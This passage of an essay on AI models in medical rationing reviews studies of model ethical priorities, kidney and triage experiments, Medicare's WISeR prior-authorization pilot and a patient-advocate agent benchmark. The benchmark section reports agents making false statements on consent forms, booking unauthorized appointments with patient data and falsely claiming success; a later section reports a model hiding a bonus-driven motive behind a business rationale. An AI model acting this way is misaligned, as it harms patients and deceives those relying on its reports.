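The odds for autonomy have a similar weakness. In committee cases, autonomy probably competed mostly with justice, which the models favored. In other cases, it competed mostly with beneficence or nonmaleficence, which the models favored less. A model with fixed priorities would produce the same pattern. Some vignettes were also hard to classify. In one, a 35-year-old woman wants an experimental gene therapy, "the neurologist and clinical ethics committee" are both concerned, and the question is what "they" should do.

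A framing effect is still plausible, and Kohane's case also suggests one, but confirming it would require comparing cases that differ only in who makes the decision. Zhao and colleagues worry that such an effect would reinforce whoever already has authority. It might also be useful, because a model that puts the patient first when advising her doctor and considers the budget when advising a committee would follow the division of labor that opponents of bedside rationing defend.

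### Working out priorities from choices

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 25 American doctors on 50 dilemmas. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain, and the parents want every treatment. The choice is between continuing intensive care and removing the breathing tube to provide comfort care. Doctors reviewed 110 cases drafted by GPT-5.2, rejected 60 and edited almost half of the rest. Each doctor answered each case once. In January 2026, each model answered each case ten times, in the role of an experienced physician advising a patient.

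The researchers call their method VALUEPRISM. It estimates how much weight a doctor or model gives each principle, in four steps:

1. Reviewers score each option on each principle: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither.
2. For each principle, the researchers subtract the second option's score from the first's.
3. They find the four weights that best predict the choices across all 50 cases.
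4. They convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Take an invented case about a scarce bed. Requesting it for the patient promotes beneficence and violates justice, and leaving it for someone in greater need does the reverse. The differences are +2 for beneficence and −2 for justice. Suppose a model's weights are 0.5 for beneficence, 0.1 for justice and 0.3 for each of the other principles. The probability *p* that it recommends requesting the bed follows from:

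$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2(0.5) - 2(0.1) = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.69$$

Beneficence's share of the model's priorities is then:

$$\frac{e^{0.5/0.262}}{e^{0.5/0.262} + e^{0.1/0.262} + 2e^{0.3/0.262}} \approx 0.47$$

Justice gets about 10%. The researchers chose the constant 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers.

The estimates for the doctors as a group and for four of the models were:

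| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |

Eight of the 12 models were no further from the group profile than 95% of the individual doctors. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which all gave autonomy much less weight. The doctors were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centers, so other doctors might have a different profile.

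The exact percentages are sensitive to the scores in the first step. When eight doctors scored the options again, they agreed with one another only 59% of the time. With the new scores, the top priority stayed the same for six of the 12 models. The ranking of models by how much they differed from the doctors changed much less, so it is more reliable than any single number in the table.

Justice ranked first for only three of these 12 models, although it had ranked first for all 11 in the rare-disease study. Claude 4 Sonnet chose justice in about 69% of eligible rare-disease cases, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave it the lowest weight of the 12 models here. The two studies used different models, measures and cases. The rare-disease vignettes often had a committee considering an expensive therapy, while VALUEPRISM covers fields from psychiatry to newborn care and puts the model in the role of the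 patient's own doctor. A model's weight on justice is therefore better understood as a response to a particular set of cases than as a fixed trait.

VALUEPRISM's justice ratings also don't measure rationing directly. In one case, the reviewers scored holding a psychiatric patient against their will as a violation of justice, a judgment that has little to do with saving resources for others.

### One model in many hospitals

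The doctors were divided in 24 of the 50 cases, with neither option getting more than 70% of their votes. The typical model, by contrast, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was about as consistent in the cases that divided the doctors as in the others.

Even when the prompt did not tell models to choose, about 99% of responses recommended one of the options. The recommendation changed 3% of the time when researchers repeated a case unchanged, less than 9% when they reworded it, and 23% when they reversed an ethically important detail, such as which treatment the patient wanted.

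Asking one model ten times is more like asking one doctor ten times than like asking 25 doctors. Each doctor answered only once, so the study cannot show whether a model is more rigid than an individual doctor. The models also differed from one another about as much as the doctors did. Chandak and colleagues worry about what happens when many patients depend on the same model, a situation they call a "deployment monoculture".

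Suppose doctors in a hospital chain face the same dilemma over a scarce bed 1,000 times a year, and 55% of them would request the bed. If they decide for themselves, they will request a bed for about 550 patients. If they all follow the same model, they will request one for all 1,000 patients or for none. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital in the chain will then get the same advice.

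Sulmasy objected to bedside rationing because similar patients could receive different care from different doctors. Using a single model would largely remove that inequality. A written rule would too, but an institution that followed Daniels and Sabin would also publish the rule and its reasons and hear appeals. When a model's default determines how care is allocated, it affects patients much as an institutional limit would, but nobody has debated or adopted it.

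A model update can also change the default without anyone at the hospital intending it. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues ran the same 50 cases on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, and its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six. The estimated weight on autonomy rose from 6% to 12%, and the estimated weight on justice fell from 14% to 6%. A hospital chain that installed such an update could change its approach to about one dilemma in eight overnight.

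Doctors may not notice this uniformity from a model's explanations. On average, the models mentioned 86% of the relevant principles on each side before making a recommendation. A doctor who reads such a balanced discussion might reasonably think the decision was close, even if the model would reach the same conclusion every time.

### Blame and the last kidney

Older models gave similarly uniform answers in a study that first circulated in 2025. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two patients for a single kidney, using 14 pairs that people had judged in earlier research. The patients differed in age, drinking habits before diagnosis and number of dependents. About 17% of the human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. When the researchers offered a coin flip as an option,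 people chose it much more often than models did.

Many models also based every choice on a single characteristic. In another set of comparisons, people generally gave age more weight than drinking, but some combinations of heavy drinking and past cancer could outweigh a patient's youth. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of age and health.

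Training on human decisions helped only partly. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small open models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people, then tested them on other choices by the same people. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. The trained models also began to flip coins, but they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where people had.

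Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, studied newer models and focused on blame. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In the main kidney vignette, two patients are identical except that Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs. Patient B has since stopped, and both patients have the same expected recovery and life expectancy. The model can give the kidney to either patient or leave the decision to chance.

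In a related vignette, models blamed patients for such behavior about as much as people did (an average of 4.43 versus 4.42 out of 5). Despite this blame, the models chose to allocate the kidney at random in 82.6% of trials, whereas 67.6% of human participants in an earlier study gave it to Patient A. The models also rated a choice based on Patient B's behavior as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 out of 7).

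Extended reasoning did not bring the models' allocations closer to people's. With it, the models rated patients as more responsible for their illness but chose at random slightly more often. Hosseini and colleagues also examined written reasoning from five models. In 97% of the trials where a model rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random, the text mentioned this responsibility and gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. That figure deserves some caution because the researchers sorted the texts mainly by keywords, and almost any defense of a random choice will mention fairness.

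The format of the experiment inflated the main result. Each model worked through many versions of the vignette in one conversation, as the human participants had. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%, still a majority but closer to the human share. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose Patient A.

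Whether Patient B could have known the risks affected the models' choices much more than people's. The models gave the kidney to Patient A in 24.2% of trials when both patients knew the risks, and in 7.5% when neither had easy access to the information. This pattern would favor patients from communities with poor access to health information.

Hosseini and colleagues do not argue that the models should behave more like the public. The two patients had the same need and the same prospects, and the Dutch triage guideline also uses a lottery when its other criteria do not distinguish between patients. A hospital worried about decisions like the one Mr. J's doctors wanted to make might well prefer the models' answer.

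The two kidney studies seem to conflict, because the older models hardly ever flipped a coin, while the newer ones usually chose at random. Hosseini and colleagues explain that patients in the earlier study differed in ways people often consider relevant, such as age. That explains only part of the difference, because some of the earlier pairs differed only in drinking and the models still tended to choose the lighter drinker. Another likely reason is that the later vignettes ruled out any difference in prognosis, so drinking no longer gave a medical reason to prefer one patient. Running the newer models on the earlier pairs would show how much the models themselves have changed.

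### Ranking a waiting room

One way to rank emergency patients with a language model is to have it compare them two at a time and let software combine the answers. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested this on records of real emergency visits. They first had each of three small models compare all 435 possible pairs among 30 patients.

The models often contradicted themselves. A model might put Ana ahead of Ben and Ben ahead of Carla, but Carla ahead of Ana. No ranking can agree with all three answers, so each patient's place depends partly on how the software breaks the circle. If *r* is the share of all groups of three that form such circles, the consistency score for a large number of patients is approximately:

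$$\zeta \approx 1 - 4r$$

If a model chose at random, a quarter of the groups would be circular and it would score 0. If 5% of the groups were circular, the score would be 0.8.

Pokharel and colleagues also checked whether two runs produced similar rankings. For the emergency patients, the Llama model had the fewest circles but the least stable rankings, while the Qwen model had the most circles and the most stable rankings. A hospital that checked only one measure could pick a model that did badly on the other.

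Collecting more comparisons made the rankings more stable but did not remove the circles, in which patient A is ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. In a standard mathematical model of such judgments, circles become rarer as the number of patients grows, because most pairs are then far apart and easy to rank. With the real records, the share of circles stayed about the same. Clinicians can be inconsistent too, as the experiment with the third ventilator patient showed, so a fair test would compare the language models with triage nurses judging the same patients.

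Neither measure would detect discrimination, because a model that always ranked one ethnic group last could still be perfectly consistent and stable. The emergency records included demographic details, but Pokharel and colleagues did not compare how the models treated different groups.

The other experiments did not test for racial bias either. The kidney study provides some evidence about age, since the earlier models it tested favored younger patients, as most people did. Dickerson and colleagues also cite previous work in which models' moral decisions changed with details such as socioeconomic status. None of this shows whether a model would repeat the problem Miller and colleagues found with the SOFA score, which made some Black patients look sicker than they were.

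### The models tested and the models in use

The experiments cover several generations of models:

| Study | Some of the models tested |
|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Chandak and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, and later GPT-5.6 Sol |
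| Hosseini and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

None of these experiments includes the strongest public models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Small, older models may still matter because hospitals can run them on their own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. Pokharel and colleagues used small open models for that reason.

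The priorities in these studies may already be out of date, given how much changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The uniformity of the models' answers is more likely to have lasted. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly identical answers in 46 of the 50 VALUEPRISM cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2. When Hosseini and colleagues collected written reasoning, the most capable models chose at random in 98% of trials, and the lightweight models did so in 72%.

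In all these experiments, the model also received a description of the patients and a short list of options. A clinical AI agent often has to draw up the options itself. If a test offers a choice between referring a man to a kidney specialist and not referring him, it cannot show whether the agent would have thought of the referral on its own.

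## AI systems that review care for insurers and for patients

Nobody in those experiments made money when a model refused care. In one American program, the companies that use AI to review care do.

Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, is a pilot that began on January 1, 2026, and is due to run until the end of 2031. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization, meaning that doctors must ask permission in advance. In 2023 the requirement applied to less than 1% of spending on Part B, which includes doctors' services and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. For the pilot, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, assigned a technology company to each of six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma,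 Texas and Washington.

The companies review 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, arthroscopic surgery for arthritic knees and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The pilot excludes emergency care and any service that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

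### From request to appeal

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the procedure. Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection:

1. She sends a request and the patient's records to the contractor, either directly or through the company that normally processes Medicare claims in her region.
2. The contractor checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules. Software may approve it without human review, but a clinician must review it before the contractor can refuse.
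3. The contractor should answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. An approval lasts 120 days.
4. If the contractor refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the field.
5. She can also give the injection anyway and bill for it. Medicare will deny the claim, and she or the patient can then appeal.

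The doctor can skip the request, but then the contractor reviews her claim before Medicare pays it, and she may not be paid for her work.

A formal appeal is possible only after the patient has had the procedure. If no doctor will risk doing it unpaid, there is no denied claim to appeal, and the patient has to hope that a resubmission succeeds.

### How a refusal earns money

CMS pays the contractors a share of the money that Medicare saves through their reviews. For each refused request that qualifies, the payment is:

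$$\text{payment} = B \times (1 - d) \times 0.25 \times q$$

*B* is Medicare's average spending in the area when a patient gets the service. The discount *d* is the share of claims for the service that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, and *q* adjusts for the quality of the contractor's work. The contractor earns nothing for an approval, but if *B* is $2,000, *d* is 3% and *q* is 1, it earns $485 for a refusal.

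CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards besides the clinician's review. CMS audits decisions, and a contractor gets only one payment per patient and service, no matter how many times it refuses the request. The contractor bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission and loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds.

The quality adjustment is weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for the pilot's records and found that low quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. In the example, a contractor earns $48,500 for 100 refusals with a full score and $48,888 for 112 refusals with the lowest. A contractor could make up for the worst score by refusing about 11% more requests, provided nobody overturned the extra refusals. CMS can also withhold payments or expel a contractor, which is probably a stronger deterrent.

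Taking away a contractor's payment after an appeal protects patients only if someone contests the refusal of care. If the doctor gives up instead, as many seem to have done with reflux drugs under Medicaid, the contractor keeps its payment.

### The first months

EFF's lawsuit also brought out letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters and the replies:

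| Contractor | CMS's complaint | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter (Arizona) | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Said the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Letters were blank or incomplete, and there were "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the released records |
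| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal was still not working after an extension | No written reply in the released records |

Two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan, but Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that this was for missing the 72-hour deadline, not for refusing too many requests.

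A high refusal rate is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how many patients qualified for the care. Contractors may refuse a request because of a technical error, so some refusals are due to bad paperwork. It would help to know how many refusals reviewers later reversed. In June, House Democrats complained in a letter that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the pilot (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

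The delays are better documented. Sixteen Washington hospitals told their state association in April that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections. In February his clinic unexpectedly told him that he needed approval, so he had to make the trip again about a month later. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care, but for a patient in pain, waiting weeks for an injection is itself a harm.

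A rushed start caused some of this. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

### The case against wasteful care

CMS argues that much of the care it pays for does patients no good. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites estimates that waste makes up 25% of American health spending and that traditional Medicare spent $1.9 to $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary procedures can also injure people. One study CMS cites linked as many as 6,700 premature deaths to treatment by providers whom the government later prosecuted for fraud or abuse.

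Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors earn more by doing more. AcademyHealth and Yaver (2026) acknowledge this incentive in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, though they are scathing about the pilot. CMS also has evidence that prior authorization can work. After Medicare required it for a few outpatient services such as eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2023. A similar program for routine ambulance trips had no measurable effect on emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

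WISeR has reduced the use of the services it targets. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, so the pilot probably caused the drop.

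The effect faded between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned what the contractors wanted to see, or patients whose requests had been delayed by a backlog may have had their procedures, in which case part of the early saving was only postponed spending. Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the missed procedures would have been wasteful, so it is unclear how much of the drop was rationing.

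Congress has argued about the pilot all year. In May, its audit office, the GAO, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. In June, a House committee voted to ban federal funding for the pilot, but that bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The pilot was still running in late 2026, under a stopgap spending law that expires on December 11. Democrats, who led the repeal attempt, take control of both chambers in January.

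### Fair limits and interested reviewers

Some objections to WISeR concern the limits themselves, and others concern the contractors' pay. Whether a limit is fair doesn't depend on whether the reviewer has a bad incentive.

The limits meet Daniels and Sabin's conditions fairly well. The pilot uses existing coverage rules, which are public, cite clinical evidence and apply to all similar patients in a region. Doctors can contest a refusal, though the formal appeal comes late. CMS enforced its deadlines, but the public learned the details through a lawsuit and still knows little about how the contractors' software works.

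The payment scheme is harder to defend. Even if everyone agrees that Medicare should not pay for arthroscopic surgery on most arthritic knees, a reviewer whose company earns $485 from a refusal has a reason to read a borderline record as failing the test. Pellegrino had the same worry about hospitals that lost money on patients who stayed too long. The doctor who requests the surgery also earns a fee if she performs it, so the patient cannot assume that either side is neutral. However, most of the savings stay with Medicare, which partly answers Daniels's objection that money saved on one patient may never help another.

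CMS could have kept the rules and the AI without paying contractors a share of the savings. According to GAO, it pays Medicare's regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. That gives them less reason to look hard for waste, and CMS says it wants to test whether a share of the savings works better. But the pilot introduced prior authorization, AI and the new payment scheme together, so comparing the six pilot states with the others cannot show which of the three caused any reduction in care. A better test would pay some contractors for each review and others for each refusal, then compare how often independent clinicians disagreed with their decisions.

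Private Medicare plans combine the two problems more tightly, because the insurer receives a fixed sum per member, keeps what it doesn't spend, and often writes some of its own rules. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, describe a rise in reports of AI-assisted blanket denials, followed by lawsuits and congressional investigations.

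### Agents that pursue care for patients

Patients can use AI too. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests whether language models can do the work of a patient advocate, someone who helps a patient get care that a clinician has already recommended. In one case, a patient with both Medicare and Medicaid needs a new walker. The agent has to find out which program pays, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier.

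The benchmark has 47 simulated cases, which the researchers built from real ones with the help of experienced advocates. The agent starts with a short brief and a few contacts, and can take up to 150 actions, such as making a call or filling in a form. To pass, it must achieve every required outcome, have permission for each protected step, use only facts it has confirmed and avoid prohibited actions. Ordinary software, rather than a language model, grades the agent by checking each step against these rules.

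Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. They achieved all the required outcomes in 921 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). Claude Opus 5 got the patient everything required in 81.6% of its runs but passed only 52.5%. Grok 4.6 had the same pass rate. No model passed more than 29% of its runs on the hardest cases. The study had no human results for comparison, and stronger models have appeared since.

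Most of the permission failures involved the patient's consent. In one case, a man wants a mobility scooter through Ohio's Medicaid program. He lets Claude Opus 5 contact his primary care office and sign a consent form for that office. The agent ticks a box stating that he has reviewed when the consent ends and how to revoke it, though it never asked him whether he had. It then books an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic he never authorized, giving the clinic his date of birth and member number. The 16 runs by various models that achieved every outcome in this case all included a false statement on the consent form.

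Runs that broke rules usually took longer than valid ones, so the violations were not shortcuts. Agents had often read a guide to consent before they violated it. Ubel's doctors exaggerated diagnoses out of loyalty to their patients, whereas these agents seem to have been careless. In both cases the form is false, and it could hurt the patient if an insurer noticed and rejected the claim.

Agents' claims of success were also unreliable. Of the 717 final reports that clearly claimed success, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not achieved everything required. A patient who believed such a report might stop pursuing the case and miss a deadline.

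When the researchers gave two models a valid sequence of steps, Gemini 3.7 Flash's pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and Muse Spark 1.2's rose from 44.0% to 97.2%. Much of the difficulty seems to be finding out who decides what, and insurers and clinics could make that easier, whether or not patients use an agent.

### When both sides have agents

The insurers in BABA-Bench follow fixed rules and do not argue back. Real insurers could respond with their own agents, and the most likely early result is more appeals. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients contest 100 of the refusals, and half of those appeals succeed, so 50 patients get care. If agents contested all 1,000, the success rate would probably fall, because people tend to contest their strongest cases. If it fell to 30%, 300 patients would get care, but reviewers would have ten times as many appeals to read, and 700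 of them would fail.

AI agents can write appeals cheaply. In BABA-Bench, a case cost between $0.20 and $5.46 on average, depending on the model. Answering an appeal costs more wherever a clinician must review each refusal. In WISeR, doctors can resubmit a request without limit, and the contractor pays for every review. If each review costs $60, nine resubmissions cost the contractor $540, more than the $485 it earns from the refusal. A clinic's agent could therefore keep resubmitting until approving even a useless procedure was cheaper for the contractor than refusing it. CMS would then have to either cap resubmissions, which would hurt patients with good cases, or let software refuse requests without a clinician.

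Prior authorization saves insurers money partly because people give up on the paperwork, and AI agents can keep filing it. If people used agents, insurers that relied on them giving up would have to pay for more care or write stricter rules. Stricter rules might be fairer than a limit that depends on patience, since everyone could at least read them, but they would also apply to people without an agent.

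Those people may be the ones who already lose most. Vasudevan and colleagues cite research showing that patients with household incomes under $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial. A free and competent agent could help them more than anyone, but one that only richer patients used would widen the gap. Two patients with the same need could also get different care because their agents differ in quality. On cases of middling difficulty, Claude Opus 5 passed 75.6% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Luna 46.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 4.4%. The insurer also has an advantage because it can learn from thousands of appeals, while a patient's agent may see only one. A company that ran agents for many patients could catch up.

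Coverage rules that depend on a test result or a documented prior treatment would leave agents less to argue about, as the MELD score did for transplant doctors. They would also make it more important that the information on the form is true. In every successful scooter run, the form contained false information.

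## Which role a clinical AI agent should take

A hospital that uses an agent has to decide how the agent should handle scarcity. If nobody decides, the agent will follow whatever priorities its training happened to produce. It could take any of four roles:

- **Advocate**: pursues its patient's interests and leaves limits to others.
- **Adviser**: recommends care for its patient after weighing the cost to other people by its own judgment.
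- **Applier**: applies criteria that someone else has published.
- **Setter**: decides what the criteria are.

In the ward doctor's case, an advocate would request the last intensive care bed for the woman with pneumonia. An adviser might tell the doctor not to request it because the man in the emergency department would benefit more. An applier would use the hospital's rule to compare the two patients, and a setter would choose that rule.

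### The case for each role

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, make the legal case for an advocate. They want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with regulated sectors such as health care and finance. They argue that telling people about a conflict of interest is not enough, because people also need the time and skill to judge it and an alternative to turn to. For example, a traveler whose agent books a business partner's hotel never sees the cheaper, better one. The duty would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages.

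The Council of Europe's *Emergent challenges in the doctor-patient relationship* traces the duty to the patient's vulnerability. A sick person is just as vulnerable when the expertise comes from a program instead of a doctor, so the duty stays the same.

These arguments are stronger against hidden interests than against rationing. Genasci Smith and colleagues worry mostly about companies that profit at the user's expense. They do not discuss patients who compete for one bed, where an agent could give up the bed for a stranger without anyone earning a commission. It is also unclear how much authority an advocate should have. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), which studies agents that help people plan care for a time when they cannot speak for themselves, describes advocacy as something between a tool and a proxy but leaves open how much people should delegate.

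Ubel's argument for bedside rationing supports using an agent as an adviser, and the agent could make better estimates than a doctor. It could look up prices, detection rates and how common a disease is, which Schafer doubted that doctors had time to do. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests why good estimates matter most when resources are short. It simulated 500 emergency patients competing for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. One policy served patients whose predicted risk passed a threshold, and another served those who would benefit most. With equally accurate predictions, the second policy achieved 18% to 25% more total benefit.

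The size of that gain means little for a real hospital, since the simulation scored both policies on roughly what the second was designed to maximize. But the simulation illustrates that the sickest patients are not always those whom a bed would help most. *Beyond Accuracy* also recommends that AI estimate benefits rather than make decisions by itself. A full adviser would go further and judge how much money a given benefit is worth, a question on which the models in the experiments differed widely.

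The argument that algorithms could ration care more fairly than doctors supports the role of applier. In *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, Segal imagines two patients who need a CT scanner at the same time. One has trouble speaking and may be having a stroke. The other is barely conscious after a car crash and may be bleeding inside the skull. The emergency department's rule is to take the most urgent case first, but this does not settle which case is more urgent. The two patients' doctors may disagree about the prognoses, and each may exaggerate to help her own patient. Doctors also find it hard to refuse someone in front of them and to admit it afterward, so most patients never learn that anyone rationed their care.

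Segal argues that an algorithm would estimate both prognoses in the same way, and that it could inform patients about rationing and start an appeal. Segal takes no position on which theory of justice the algorithm should follow, and would not rely on such algorithms until the technology has matured.

Programmers also have to state what such an algorithm should aim for. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* counts this as an advantage, because doctors often use personal ideas of fairness that nobody has examined. The advantage disappears if a hospital simply asks a language model to rank patients, because nobody has to write down an aim. *'Leading by Science' through Covid-19* argues that using the English health service's pandemic data store to allocate resources would be like running a triage protocol for the whole country, and that without transparency the public could not be sure of benefiting.

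Liver transplantation already comes close to using an applier. In the United Kingdom, livers go first to patients on a "super-urgent" list. A formula then ranks everyone else using 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023, *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*). Machine-learning models predict outcomes better than older scores such as MELD, but *Beyond generic principles* finds that the work of turning them into ethically governed allocation systems is far from complete.

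There is a case for letting software learn the criteria from past decisions, though few people would let it choose them outright. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues describe training a model on the decisions of transplant committees. Nobody would then have to state exactly how to weigh urgency against expected survival, and training on many committees might reduce the bias of any one. But the model could also make old biases systematic, and it could not carry out a reform, such as giving better access to a group that past committees had neglected.

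An AI agent that set rationing criteria would also have to choose among values on which people disagree. When Heydari and colleagues asked laypeople and clinicians to pick a policy for allocating scarce treatment, no policy was the favorite of even a quarter of either group. Ranisch and Salloch argue that no technology can resolve the trade-off between one patient's welfare and justice. Software can help people who set criteria by simulating the results of each rule, as researchers did with ventilator protocols. But a person should make the choice, because citizens who dislike it need someone they can vote out or at least replace.

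### How the arguments about doctors apply to software

Ubel thought doctors had to ration because rules detailed enough to fit every patient would cost too much to run. Software weakens this argument considerably. A program could check Ms. Johnson's records in seconds to see whether she had already tried the cheaper reflux drug or had an infection that called for the expensive one. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that insurers approve most requests for prior authorization, so software could approve the clear ones and leave the rest to medical reviewers. Brot and colleagues found that approval rules for every drug would cost more in paperwork than they saved, but that might change if processing a form cost a few cents.

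Someone would still have to define "severe" reflux, and agents can game rules too. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes how this could escalate. A clinic's agent documents care in whatever way pays best, the insurer's agent learns to refuse more, and each side adapts to the other. Because the agents on each side are often similar models, they could all drift the same way, and auditing one side would not reveal the problem. The paper's evidence comes from financial markets, so for health care this is only a prediction.

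Agents also get facts wrong without any such pressure. Vasudevan and colleagues found that the agent acted or sent a message without evidence in 126 of the 921 runs that got patients everything they needed. Rules that are easy to apply can replace a doctor's discretion only if someone checks the facts that go into them.

Using one model everywhere removes much of the variation between doctors that Sulmasy objected to, but it also repeats the same mistakes everywhere. If each doctor misses a disease in 10% of patients, and different doctors' mistakes are unrelated, three doctors in a row will miss it in 0.1% of patients (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three rely on a model that always misses it in the same 10% of patients, they will still miss it in 10%.

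*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that people exaggerate this danger, at least in hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without a job whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90 different ones. Likewise, sharing an algorithm changes which patients go without an intensive care bed, but not how many. Referrals and drug approvals are different if a patient gets them by scoring above a fixed threshold. Hedden and Raghavan accept that in such cases people have a better chance when different algorithms judge them.

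They add that bias may be easier to detect when one algorithm produces all the outcomes. A hospital chain that found an error like SOFA's overestimate of risk for Black patients could correct it at every site. A shared model is therefore easier to defend for allocating a fixed number of beds than for deciding who sees a specialist.

Loyalty may matter more for software than for doctors. A patient can at least ask who employs her doctor and on what terms, but she can't see an agent's instructions, which may come from its developer, a hospital and an insurer. Ranisch and Salloch expect clinics and insurers to influence networks of medical agents, with one coordinating agent settling conflicts in the background. According to Mello and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when AI has been used by the insurer.

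*Loyalty Capture* (2026) gives an example of how a private interest can lead to a recommendation that is justified on ordinary grounds. In one business scenario, a chief executive's bonus depended on operating income of $9.8 million, and the forecast was $30,000 short. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the bonus and calculated that ending a research program would save $75,000. The reason then given for ending the program was that proven products offered a better near-term return. An agent given a hospital's savings target might similarly recommend an early discharge and give a clinical reason for it.

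People may find it easier to trust an agent that allocates openly than one that claims to be on their side. In an online survey of 172 British people by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, 69.2% found it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers, and 72.7% disagreed that this would make them less likely to donate their organs, but 61.6% thought it would dehumanize health care. The sample was small, and nobody in it had to accept being refused treatment.

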